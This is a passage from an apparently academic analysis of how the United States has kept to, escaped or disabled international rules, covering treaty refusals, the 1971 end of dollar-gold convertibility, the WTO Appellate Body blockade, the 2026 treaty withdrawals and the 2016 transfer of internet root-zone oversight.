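| Landmine treaty | Clinton declined to sign in September 1997. | All members equally | Mines that helped defend South Korea |
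| Nuclear test ban | The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 for and 51 against. | All members equally | The option of testing again |
| Bioweapons protocol | The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. | All members equally | Some secrecy for biodefence and drug companies |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Bush gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. | The United States and Russia | A nationwide missile defence |
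| International Criminal Court | It voted against the court's statute in 1998, when 120 states voted for it and 7 against. Clinton signed in 2000, and Bush renounced the signature in May 2002. | Members' nationals, and anyone accused of crimes on members' territory | Possible prosecution of American soldiers and officials |
| UN Charter limits on force | It invaded Iraq in March 2003 without Security Council approval. | All UN members | Delaying or abandoning the war |

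Kyoto would probably have cost the American economy the most. Its target for American emissions was 7 per cent below their 1990 level, and they were already about a tenth above that level, so the necessary cut was much larger. In the Byrd-Hagel resolution, senators opposed any deal that limited industrial countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. They were refusing to accept a cost that China, a rising competitor, would escape.

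Clinton had called for eliminating landmines. At the final negotiations he asked for an exception for Korea and more time to find substitutes, but the other governments refused. Their rules let them adopt the treaty by a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not block it. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

The Senate's vote against a nuclear test ban is the hardest to reconcile with Ikenberry's theory. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, more than any other country, and a ban would have preserved the advantage in knowledge it had gained from them, which is almost exactly the kind of lock-in a leader should want. Opponents in the Senate argued that other states might cheat undetected and that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads again. The United States had not tested since 1992 and did not resume after the vote, so it continued to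 observe the restraint but gave up its best chance to bind other states to it.

The bioweapons protocol would have added declarations and laboratory visits to the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. American officials argued that the visits would miss cheats while exposing secrets. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry in the world, and so more secrets to protect than any other country. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks.

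The United States faced few consequences for leaving the missile treaty. Bush did not need a vote in Congress, and President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia responded by saying it was no longer bound by an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. By then the two presidents had signed a new arms-reduction treaty.

American negotiators had wanted the Security Council to control the International Criminal Court's cases, so that the United States could veto a prosecution, but they did not get this. In March 2005, the Council voted 11 to none to refer the atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, to the court. The United States could have vetoed the referral but abstained, after obtaining a clause that shielded its own personnel.

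The United States had fought without the Security Council's approval before Iraq. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo, with Russia and China opposed. The NATO allies had approved that campaign, though, and some vetoed particular targets, which annoyed American commanders. When NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time after the attacks of September 2001, Washington accepted some help but ran the war in Afghanistan mainly outside NATO's command.

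### Unipolarity, the Senate and September 2001

Jervis (2006), in *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, found it puzzling that the United States was acting more like a revolutionary power, since the state that benefits most from an order should be the most anxious to preserve it. He thought the lack of a rival had freed it to pursue larger aims but had also increased its fears. A state with worldwide interests can feel threatened by trouble anywhere, and each frontier it secures gives it another to worry about. His later article *Unipolarity* argues that realism itself gives grounds to expect such a state to seek further expansion.

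Jervis's account of international law fits the record particularly well. A hegemon should generally like international law because powerful states write most of it, but law applies the same rules to everyone, and a hegemon does things that it wants no other state to do. The Bush administration claimed a right to preventive war that it denied to others. American troops also did much of the most dangerous work abroad, so they would be more exposed to an international court than other countries' troops. Jervis doubted that a hegemon could live by any rules written in advance, because they could not cover every emergency in which it might have to act.

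Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *International Relations Theory and the Case Against Unilateralism*, found that the theories behind warnings against unilateralism did not show that it had to do the United States serious harm. Most scholars believed that acting alone would provoke a hostile coalition, waste opportunities for cooperation and make American leadership less legitimate. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), they argued that balancing, economic dependence, reputation and legitimacy all constrained the United States only weakly. They doubted that failing to cooperate in one institution would ruin the country's reputation in all the others. If they are right, a government could reject the Kyoto Protocol and still find partners for a trade deal.

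They also thought the United States should use this freedom to reform international institutions. *Introduction* (Simms, 2011) presents responses to their book, including one in which the political scientist Erik Voeten finds a flaw in this advice. If institutions don't restrain the leader, other states lose the reason Ikenberry gives for accepting those institutions. Other countries were also much richer than in 1945 and could build institutions without American help, as the Europeans did with the criminal court.

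Unipolarity can explain why the United States was able to refuse rules, but not why it also helped create the WTO. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the distribution of power doesn't determine whether the leading state acts alone. The leader's expectations may matter more, because a government that plans never to decline has little use for rules that would protect its interests after a decline. The Pentagon's draft strategy of 1992 aimed to stop any equal from emerging, and in June 2002 Bush said that America intended to keep its military strengths "beyond challenge".

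The Senate explains part of this record. American promises are hard to make as well as to break because of the veto points in the political system, and Clinton signed both the Kyoto Protocol and the International Criminal Court's statute without submitting either to a Senate that would have rejected them. But the Senate did not make Bush leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or reject the bioweapons protocol, and Clinton turned down the landmine treaty on military advice. Congress did vote on the Iraq war, authorising it in October 2002 by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate.

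The attacks of September 2001 came too late to explain most of the refusals. The Senate had already voted on climate and nuclear testing, and Bush had announced in May 2001 that he wanted to move beyond the missile treaty. These dates also make it hard to blame his administration alone, as Ikenberry did when he called its strategy a "radical departure" from the postwar approach (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *John Ikenberry at TPMCafes*).

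The attacks matter much more in explaining the Iraq war, although Jervis thinks they don't fully explain even that. He also points to Bush's religious conviction and to an old American belief that the country is safe only among democracies. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that the war's main architects wanted to preserve American primacy in the Gulf and to make an example that North Korea and Iran would notice. In their account, the attacks made these aims more urgent by raising the fear of weapons that deterrence might not stop. The argument suits Ikenberry, because it clears liberal internationalists like him of most of the blame. But it creates a problem for his theory, since leaders who wanted to preserve their country's position chose war rather than the institutions he thinks would have preserved it better.

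### What Iraq cost, and who pushed back

Other governments penalized the United States for invading Iraq in 2003 mostly by declining to help. When the United States drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991 with the Security Council's approval, other countries covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost. Germany and Japan gave some $16 billion of this without sending combat troops. The United States paid for nearly all of the second war, which the Council had not approved, and by the end of 2008 Congress had provided more than $600 billion. The comparison exaggerates the value of the Council's approval, because Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had obvious reasons of their own to pay in 1991, and the second war lasted much longer.

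Turkey's refusal was a clearer loss for the United States. Washington wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south, and offered Turkey billions of dollars for the use of its territory. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstentions left the motion just short of the majority it needed. An American division's equipment had to go by sea to Kuwait instead.

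Much of the cooperation continued. In May 2003 the Security Council voted 14 to none to lift sanctions on Iraq and recognise the United States and Britain as occupying powers. France, Germany and Russia, which had opposed the invasion, all voted in favour.

No coalition formed against the United States either. Simms recalls talk of a Russian and Chinese alliance after Kosovo and of a Franco-German one over Iraq. The European effort produced little more than a small meeting that critics mocked as the "chocolate summit". In their reply to critics, Brooks and Wohlforth blame the high costs of the Iraq war on the occupation and the insurgency. They note that Mearsheimer and other realists opposed the invasion in advance but did not warn that other great powers would balance against the United States.

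Some scholars saw resistance to American policy as "soft balancing", in which states use diplomacy and institutions to frustrate a stronger one without confronting it militarily. Brooks and Wohlforth think that ordinary politics explains most of these cases. The German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, for example, stepped up his opposition to invading Iraq in 2002 for domestic reasons. Voeten accepts this, but compares him with Helmut Kohl, who supported the deployment of American missiles in the early 1980s although most Germans wanted to postpone it. The Soviet threat that Kohl had to consider was gone by 2002. Its disappearance had therefore made it easier for American allies to say no, even if none of them was trying to weaken the United States.

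China's military growth makes it harder to judge whether other states balanced against the United States. Its share of world military spending rose from 2.2 per cent in 1994 to 12.2 per cent in 2015, according to Brookings. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, still found the world "largely devoid" of balancing, because other countries could not match American power by arming or forming alliances. This test is demanding because a state can arm against a leader for decades before it comes close to matching the leader's power.

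### What an unrivalled leader accepted

Hinnebusch, in *The Iraq War and International Relations*, concludes that neither a balance of power nor liberal institutions could restrain the United States. That is hard to dispute for the decision to invade, but less than nine months later the same administration withdrew its steel tariffs. The European Union's market was similar in size to the American one, and it could quickly hurt American exporters on its own. No government had comparable leverage over the invasion, and Antigua had very little in its dispute over gambling. Because the WTO's rules were the same for the European Union and Antigua, much of the rules' force against the United States came from the other party's leverage.

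The United States accepted binding WTO rules because it wanted other countries to obey them too. It promised to defend more countries through NATO but kept its freedom to fight outside the alliance. It was much less willing to accept limits on its own weapons and wars, especially where it had no veto. Its abstention on Darfur suggests that it could tolerate an international court when the court was judging others.

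The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 to 26, although it bans a whole class of weapons for every member and allows inspections of private chemical plants. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons. The ban required the United States to give up little more, because a 1985 law had already ordered the destruction of most of its chemical weapons. The United States had also stopped testing nuclear weapons before the Senate voted on the test ban, but many senators thought it might want to resume.

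## Leaving one's own rules: from the 1971 gold decision to the WTO

A leader can escape a rule without leaving the institution the rule belongs to. The United States led the founding of both the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. In 1971 it broke its most important monetary promise, to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, but stayed in the IMF. Since 2017 it has blocked the WTO from appointing appeal judges while remaining a member.

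### The promise to pay in gold

The Fund's rules required each member to keep its currency close to a declared value. Most governments did this by buying and selling their currency for dollars. The United States did it by exchanging dollars for gold, at $35 an ounce, whenever a foreign government or central bank asked. In return, other countries kept dollars as reserves, which let the United States pay for imports, foreign investment and troops overseas with its own money.

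The promise seemed safe at first. According to Ghizoni's *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*, the United States held about three-quarters of the world's official gold. Countries that were still rebuilding also needed dollars to buy American goods. As they recovered, they accumulated more dollars than they wanted. The Office of the Historian's *Table, February 4* puts the American gold stock at $16.0 billion in September 1962. By 1966 it had fallen to $13.2 billion, according to the IMF's *Money Matters*, while foreign governments and central banks held over $14 billion in dollars. Only $3.2 billion of the gold was available to them, because the rest had to back money at home. Congress removed that requirement in 1968, but by then the gap was much wider. Irwin's (2012) *The Nixon Shock after Forty Years* puts foreign dollar holdings in the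 late 1960s at nearly $50 billion and the gold stock at about $10 billion. The two figures for foreign holdings may not cover exactly the same holders, but the gold stock alone had shrunk by more than a third since 1962.

The economist Eichengreen compares the United States in these years to a bank that could fail if all its depositors withdrew their money at once. Foreign central banks served as its deposit insurance because they wanted to preserve the system and were willing, up to a point, to hold dollars. From 1961, seven of them pooled gold with the United States to hold the market price at $35 an ounce. France withdrew, and the pool collapsed in March 1968. The Federal Reserve also arranged currency swaps that partly protected its partners against a fall in the dollar, so that they would not ask for gold.

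A country with this problem would normally devalue, but the United States could not easily do so because other countries had fixed their currencies to the dollar. If it raised the price of gold, they could do the same and leave exchange rates unchanged. Higher interest rates would have helped, but the Federal Reserve feared a recession. Washington therefore wanted other governments to raise the value of their currencies. Japan, which had kept the yen at 360 to the dollar since 1949, was the most determined to refuse.

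In May 1971, Treasury staff estimated that the dollar was 10 to 15 per cent too high and proposed ways to put pressure on other governments, including suspending gold sales, restricting trade and reducing American forces in Europe and Japan. The United States had sent troops to Europe twenty years earlier to reassure its allies, and its officials were now considering using them as leverage in a dispute about exchange rates.

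### August to December 1971

In the second week of August, foreign central banks bought about $3.7 billion to stop their currencies from rising. On Friday the 13th, President Nixon took his economic advisers to Camp David for the weekend. He did not invite the State Department or the National Security Council, and Irwin reports that neither knew about the meeting.

On Sunday evening Nixon announced that he was suspending the exchange of dollars for gold "temporarily". He also froze wages and prices for 90 days and imposed a 10 per cent surcharge on imports. In *President Nixon's Address Announcing his New Economic Policy, The Challenge of Peace*, Nixon (1971) said that the United States had helped its allies recover and no longer needed "to compete with one hand tied behind her back". The phrase aptly describes strategic restraint as seen by a leader that had tired of it.

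Suspending gold sales protected the gold but did not force any country to change its exchange rate. Japan could still hold the yen down by buying dollars, and it bought $1.3 billion in the next two days. The surcharge was meant to make this expensive, and Treasury Secretary John Connally wanted to keep it until other governments agreed to new rates. When Nixon asked at Camp David whether those governments could retaliate, his adviser Peter Peterson replied that GATT trade rules did not allow it if the surcharge was a response to a payments deficit. The Americans were relying on postwar trade rules to protect them while they broke the postwar monetary rules.

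The surcharge was less severe than it sounded. It exempted duty-free goods and goods already under quotas, so it applied to only about half of American imports. It affected about 30 per cent of Japan's exports but only 4 per cent of France's. Dock strikes during the same months make its effect on trade hard to measure, but Irwin finds weak evidence that it cut the imports it covered by about 2 per cent.

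Other governments resisted for four months. The European Economic Community complained to the GATT, and in October Denmark imposed a 10 per cent surcharge of its own. A GATT working party called the American surcharge inappropriate, although the IMF had advised that it was within the bounds of what was necessary. Arthur Burns, the head of the Federal Reserve, showed National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger a list of measures that trading partners were planning, and Kissinger urged Nixon to settle. Nixon was reluctant because the surcharge was popular, with 71 per cent of Americans approving of it in one poll.

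Nixon broke the deadlock in mid-December by agreeing with President Georges Pompidou of France to raise the official price of gold, which he and Connally had both resisted. A few days later, ten leading industrial countries met at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. They agreed to raise the price of gold to $38 an ounce, the yen by 16.9 per cent against the dollar and the mark by 13.57 per cent. Connally had first asked for currency rises of 24 and 18 per cent respectively. Nixon removed the surcharge two days after the agreement.

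It is hard to say how much the surcharge achieved. Japanese business leaders quickly decided they would prefer a stronger yen, which suggests it worked on Japan, its main target. But the mark and the yen were already trading close to the new rates before the conference, and the rush to sell dollars might have been enough without the surcharge. France, which had little to lose from the surcharge, got much of what it wanted.

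The new rates did not last. Britain let the pound float in June 1972. The United States devalued again on 12 February 1973, and on 1 March European governments closed their currency markets. When the markets reopened two weeks later, exchange rates floated, as the Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods* recounts. The United States never resumed gold sales.

### What Washington kept

The IMF survived the loss of its main rule. Its members amended its articles to allow floating rates, and it turned increasingly to lending to countries in financial trouble. The United States kept enough votes to block the fund's most important decisions. The dollar remained the main reserve currency because foreign central banks had no other currency with markets large enough to replace it, and it still makes up more than half of the foreign currency reserves that governments report. The United States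 therefore kept most of the benefits of issuing that currency, even though it no longer had to convert foreign governments' dollars into gold.

When American industry lost ground to Japan and West Germany, the United States responded by breaking a rule. This seems to count against the argument that a leader past its peak has the most to gain from staying in. But as the American lead shrank, the promise to pay in gold became more expensive, while votes that reflected the country's position in 1944 became more useful. The United States dropped the promise and kept the votes. A declining leader may therefore keep to rules that preserve its advantages but be quite unreliable about those that require it to pay.

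In August 1971 the United States had only $10 billion in gold against nearly $50 billion in claims, so its decision could be seen as closer to bankruptcy than to betrayal. But the shortage came partly from earlier American choices, including the decision not to raise interest rates, and Washington also imposed a tax on its creditors, which a bankrupt does not usually do. *Britain, Nixon and the End of Bretton Woods* blames rising American inflation and a decline in monetary cooperation, and Washington had considerable control over both.

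### How one member could stop WTO appeals

Trade law gave the United States a quieter way to leave its own rules. When one WTO member brings a complaint against another, a three-person panel hears it first. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members serving four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them hear each appeal.

A single government cannot block a WTO ruling, but it can block the appointment of an appellate judge, because members choose these judges by consensus in a committee called the Dispute Settlement Body. Members may not adopt a panel's ruling until any appeal against it is complete. If there are no judges to hear appeals, a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved for good.

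The United States began objecting to particular judges on the WTO's Appellate Body before Donald Trump took office. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean, because it thought that decisions he had joined went beyond the questions in dispute. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving one. President Biden continued to block appointments, and so has Trump in his second term.

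### The American case

Some of the United States' complaints were about procedure. The rules give the Appellate Body 90 days to decide, but it often took longer without asking the parties. Judges stayed on cases after their terms had ended. The United States also objected that they reviewed questions of fact, gave opinions on points a case did not require them to settle, and expected panels to treat their earlier decisions as binding precedent.

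The complaints about substance mattered more. One was over "zeroing", an American method of calculating whether foreign firms were selling goods too cheaply. Suppose a firm sells one item at $10 below the fair price and another at $10 above it. Its average price is fair. Zeroing counts the second item as 0 instead of as an offsetting $10, so the average shortfall becomes $5 and the United States can impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice. American officials replied that the 1994 agreement did not clearly forbid it and required judges to accept any permissible reading by a national authority.

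Another dispute was about China. In 2011 the Appellate Body held that a company is not a "public body" merely because a government owns it. This made it harder to treat cheap supplies from Chinese state companies as subsidies. The US government thought the judges had weakened its defences against the one economy that could rival its own.

The American case is strongest on the lack of a remedy for mistaken rulings. A national legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a law can change the law. WTO members almost never agree on changes to their treaties, so a mistaken interpretation could last indefinitely. The United States could argue that it had accepted a written bargain and that the judges had altered it. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* reports a related complaint from Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, that litigation was stifling negotiation. IISD accepts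 that governments may occasionally have tried to get through litigation what they could not have won in a negotiation.

However, the United States refused a compromise that New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted in late 2019. In the draft decision, he accepted many of the procedural complaints, restating the 90-day limit and saying that earlier rulings were not binding precedents. American officials said that members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules. The point was reasonable, but no administration since has said exactly which changes would be enough to end the blockade.

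The dispute also exposes a difficulty for binding theory. An independent court makes a leader's promise more believable because the leader can't control the judges' decisions, but for the same reason the court may bind the leader to something it never meant to accept. The consensus rule gave the United States a way out, though it gives every member, however small, the same power.

### Appeals into the void

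Trade lawyers say a government appeals "into the void" when it appeals to a body that has no judges. By September 2026 there had been 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States made several of them. It appealed against rulings on its steel and aluminium tariffs in January 2023 and against one on its clean-energy tax credits in early 2026, according to the WTO news item *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

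Other governments can do the same to the United States. In August 2023 a panel found that China had broken the rules by retaliating against American steel tariffs. China appealed, so the United States could not enforce the ruling. This is a loss for a country that has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member.

Members still let some rulings stand. The United States did not appeal when it lost a case in 2021 over duties on Spanish olives, although the EU was still seeking permission to retaliate four years later. In October 2026 the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a "myth" that the dispute system had stopped functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since 2019. That is about eight a year, compared with about 24 a year over the WTO's first quarter-century, so the system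 functions but governments use it much less.

In 2020 a group of WTO members, including the EU, China and Brazil, built a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It rests on an article of the WTO's rules that lets members settle disputes by arbitration. Participants promise not to appeal into the void in disputes with each other, and instead to take any appeal to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. After Cambodia joined, the arrangement had 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. It had resolved only two appeals when the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* appeared, but participants may be settling more cases because they know they can't escape a ruling.

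The arrangement preserves binding appeals among its members, but it does not bind the United States, which has not joined. The EU tried to deal with this in 2021 by changing its law to let it retaliate against a country that blocked a ruling by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body. This may deter some countries, but it depends on the size of the EU's market, so it is little help to a small WTO member with a similar complaint.

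The members could perhaps have overruled the United States. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* proposes that the WTO's General Council, its main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, appoint judges by vote instead. Many governments dislike this idea because they want to keep their own power to block decisions. They also worry about losing leverage for reform, so the article suggests appointing fewer than seven judges at first. Even if the vote succeeded, the United States could refuse to obey the new judges or leave the WTO.

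At most meetings, a group of 130 members proposes starting the selection of Appellate Body judges, and the United States refuses. *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time* (Knolle, 2025) reported the refusal of October 2025, and *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reported the hundredth, on 25 September 2026.

### Tariffs and reform in 2026

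In a reform paper sent to the WTO in December 2025, the United States proposed letting groups of members make agreements without everyone's consent and giving fewer countries the special treatment reserved for developing ones. It also questioned the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member that lowers a tariff for one country must normally lower it for all. Questioning that rule goes well beyond a complaint about judges, since most-favoured-nation treatment is the first article of the GATT, which the United States helped write in 1947.

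When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States and 24 co-sponsors wanted to make permanent a ban on customs duties for software downloads, streaming and other electronic transmissions, which members had renewed since 1998. Some developing countries feared losing revenue, the talks failed, and the ban lapsed on 30 March. The same consensus rule that lets the United States block the appointment of WTO judges had let other members block the permanent ban. By May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed to a permanent ban among themselves. dpa-AFX's *WTO Is Ineffective And Dysfunctional, Says USTR* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, wrote afterwards that the WTO was ineffective and that the United States would act regionally, bilaterally or alone.

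The United States was already acting alone on tariffs. After Nixon's 1971 import surcharge, Congress passed a law that let presidents impose a surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. No president used it for half a century, until Trump did in February 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs he had imposed without Congress. Nixon's aim had been narrower. Irwin stresses in *The Nixon Shock and the Trading System* that the 1971 surcharge was meant to move exchange rates, not to protect American firms, and Nixon removed it once exchange rates had moved.

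In July 2026 the administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it punish practices it judges unfair, and Brazil was among the targets. Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* describes an extra tariff of 25 per cent over matters such as digital payments and illegal deforestation, and another of 12.5 per cent over alleged forced labour. Some goods face both. The two tariffs cover about $9.3 billion of Brazil's annual exports to the United States, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). Washington had largely given up imposing such penalties on its own judgement when it joined the WTO.

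Brazil asked the WTO for a panel, and the United States blocked the request on 24 November. The rules allow it to do so only once, so Brazil can obtain a panel at the meeting scheduled for 17 December. If Brazil wins, the United States can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, 31 of them linked to the United Nations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "irrelevant to or in conflict with our interests". The best known is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments hold their annual climate talks. No country had left it before.

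An order to leave an organization does not itself end membership. The climate convention requires a year's notice, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives 2027 as the date of exit. The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026 and the Paris Agreement on 27 January, but under orders Trump had signed a year earlier. Many of the other bodies on the list are UN offices, which a country cannot leave while it remains in the UN. For these, the order required officials to stop taking part and stop paying as far as the law allowed, so it began to affect some bodies almost immediately, without any formal exit. More departures followed, including one from a European anti-corruption watchdog in September.

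The climate convention put little restraint on the United States. It requires members to report their emissions but does not require the United States to cut them (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*). Leaving it saved the administration little except money and attention. Leaving may constrain a future president more than membership did, because a country must belong to the convention to rejoin the Paris Agreement, and it is unclear whether returning to the convention would need another Senate vote.

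### Four ways out

Withholding dues is an older American method. In 1985 Congress limited the country's UN contributions until large contributors had more say over the budget, and by the late 1990s the United States owed more than $1 billion. A member that owes two full years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, and the United States came close. In 1996 it also lost its seat on the committee that examines the UN's budget, which diplomats widely attributed to the debt. The United States then offered to pay $926 million in return for reforms, and in December 2000 the other members cut its maximum share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent. By early 2026 it was in arrears again, owing the UN about $2 billion.

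| Route and main case | What the United States paid | Who retaliated | Relative decline or strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach: gold, 1971 | Strained alliances and a formal devaluation that Nixon had resisted | Denmark imposed a surcharge and the EEC complained. Others made plans. | Decline supplied the motive, and the American market supplied the leverage |
| Disabling from inside: WTO appeals, since 2017 | The power to enforce its own victories | Nobody directly, but others built a substitute and the EU changed its law | Mostly worry about China's rise, though objections to the judges were older |
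| Non-payment: UN dues, 1985–2000 | Goodwill, a committee seat and nearly its vote | Members who voted against it for the committee | Strength, because the UN needed its money |
| Formal exit: climate agreements, 2026 | A vote on future rules, and a year's delay | Nobody so far | Neither: a change of government explains it better |

Openly breaking the rules was the fastest way to escape them and provoked the strongest reaction. The 1971 surcharge immediately hurt particular exporters, whose governments could respond with tariffs. Blocking the appointment of WTO judges does more lasting damage, but the harm is spread over so many countries and years that no government has enough reason in any one month to start a trade war. A leader that wants to avoid punishment is probably safest disabling an institution from inside, especially if it can point to real faults in it.

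Formal exit is more honest, since other members know the leader has left and can plan accordingly. In some cases it is also the easiest route to reverse. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. By contrast, it has never resumed exchanging dollars for gold, and confidence in a revived Appellate Body would take years to rebuild because members would know that a single objection could block appointments and leave it empty again.

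In 1971, and to a lesser degree at the WTO, the United States attacked rules because they had become more burdensome as others caught up, not because its own power had suddenly grown. Its trading partners could still hurt it. Those on Burns's list bought enough American goods that Kissinger took their plans seriously and used them to argue for ending the surcharge.

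## The 2016 transfer of the internet's root zone

On 1 October 2016 the United States gave up its authority over the internet's root zone, an authority that dated from the network's origins in Defense Department research. The United States escaped rules it had helped write on gold and at the WTO. Here, no rule required it to act, and it could have kept its authority for three more years just by extending a contract.

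### What the United States controlled

Every domain name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .uk. The root zone is a file that lists these endings and the addresses of the servers that hold the records for each. When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver, which usually belongs to their internet provider, finds the right server by working down from this list. If an ending disappeared from the file, people would soon be unable to find any site that used it. Whoever approves changes to the file could, in principle, take a whole country's domain offline.

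In 1998 the Clinton administration passed the management of this system to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new non-profit in California. Its board makes policy with advice from engineers, companies, users and governments, an arrangement its supporters call "multistakeholder". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), no statute gave the US government authority over domain names. Its power came mainly from a contract in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, engaged ICANN to perform the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Under the contract, ICANN kept the central registries of internet addresses and technical codes and processed changes to the root zone, and NTIA had the right to approve each change.

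Before October 2016, if the operator of .uk wanted to replace one of its servers, it sent a request to ICANN's IANA staff, who checked that the request was genuine and that the new server worked. They forwarded the request to NTIA, which simply verified that ICANN had followed its own policies, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. NTIA then authorised Verisign, the American company that runs .com, to make the change. Verisign edited the root file and distributed it to the operators of the root servers, the machines that resolvers consult.

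A request to change the root zone now goes to Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate, which checks it and sends it straight to Verisign. Santo (2016) reported in *GOP Fails to Block Transfer of Net-Naming Operation* that the same people do the same work there. The old and new systems ran side by side for 90 days before the switch, and ICANN (2016) reported no unexplained differences between them. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) states that the IANA contract expired on 1 October, but Verisign needed American approval for changes until 20 October. Verisign's new contract with ICANN took effect four days later.

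NTIA never refused a change that ICANN sent it, but American influence was greater than this implies because NTIA could also apply pressure earlier. In 2005 its head wrote to ICANN about thousands of complaints over a planned .xxx domain for pornography and asked for more time to consider them. Other governments were uneasy too, and ICANN didn't approve the domain until 2011. In 2012 NTIA announced that neither ICANN nor any other bidder for the next IANA contract had met its requirements, which included a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. ICANN had to bid again to keep the work.

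### Why Washington let go

The Commerce Department had promised in 1998 to let the private sector lead the management of domain names, and NTIA presented the transfer as the last step in keeping that promise. The promise can't explain the timing, because earlier officials had backed away from it. In 2005 the Bush administration announced that it would keep authorising changes to the root file, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. Principles on the internet's domain name and addressing system*. Three years later, when ICANN wanted to take over distributing the root file from Verisign, NTIA replied that it was not discussing any change of roles, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US will not give up oversight of internet domain name root zone* (2008).

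Other governments had been asking why one country should hold this power. Some wanted to move it to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency, where each state has one vote. The Taipei Times (2005) reported a worse possibility, that countries unwilling to accept American control might set up a separate domain name system. Two people could then type the same address and reach different websites. At a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005, governments agreed to a compromise that left the root under US control and created the Internet Governance Forum, which can discuss policy but not decide it.

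The dispute intensified again in December 2012, when 89 countries signed a revised ITU treaty in Dubai. The United States and many of its allies rejected the treaty, partly because they feared it would give governments more say over the internet. This position was awkward for the United States because it was the only government with formal control over the root zone.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how widely the agency spied on internet traffic. The disclosures made it harder to present the United States as a neutral caretaker of the root zone, even though the zone was of little use for spying because it contains no messages and is public. That October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions". Their statement probably worried the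 US government more than complaints from Russia or China, because these organisations had been its main allies against control by the UN.

By then roughly nine in ten internet users lived outside the United States. A split would have hurt American companies that sold services worldwide, while the right to approve changes brought the US government very little benefit. The government was in a similar position to the leader past its peak in the earlier numerical example, with good reason to give up something now so that an arrangement it liked would last longer.

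### The terms of the transfer

On 14 March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to organise a plan for replacing NTIA. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of IANA's customers, and keep the internet open. NTIA would also reject any plan that put a government or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. This last condition ruled out the ITU, but the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, welcomed the announcement, according to CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014).

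Thirty people from 13 communities coordinated the transition plan, according to the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal*. The groups responsible for internet addresses and technical codes finished their parts by January 2015. They already used ICANN as an outside contractor, so they could rely on their own agreements with it. Domain names took longer because ICANN both made the policy and carried it out. Some participants wanted a new outside body to supervise the work, while others were willing to trust ICANN if it became more accountable. They compromised by letting ICANN take over NTIA's supervisory role and moving the technical work into the new affiliate, which a future review could separate from ICANN altogether.

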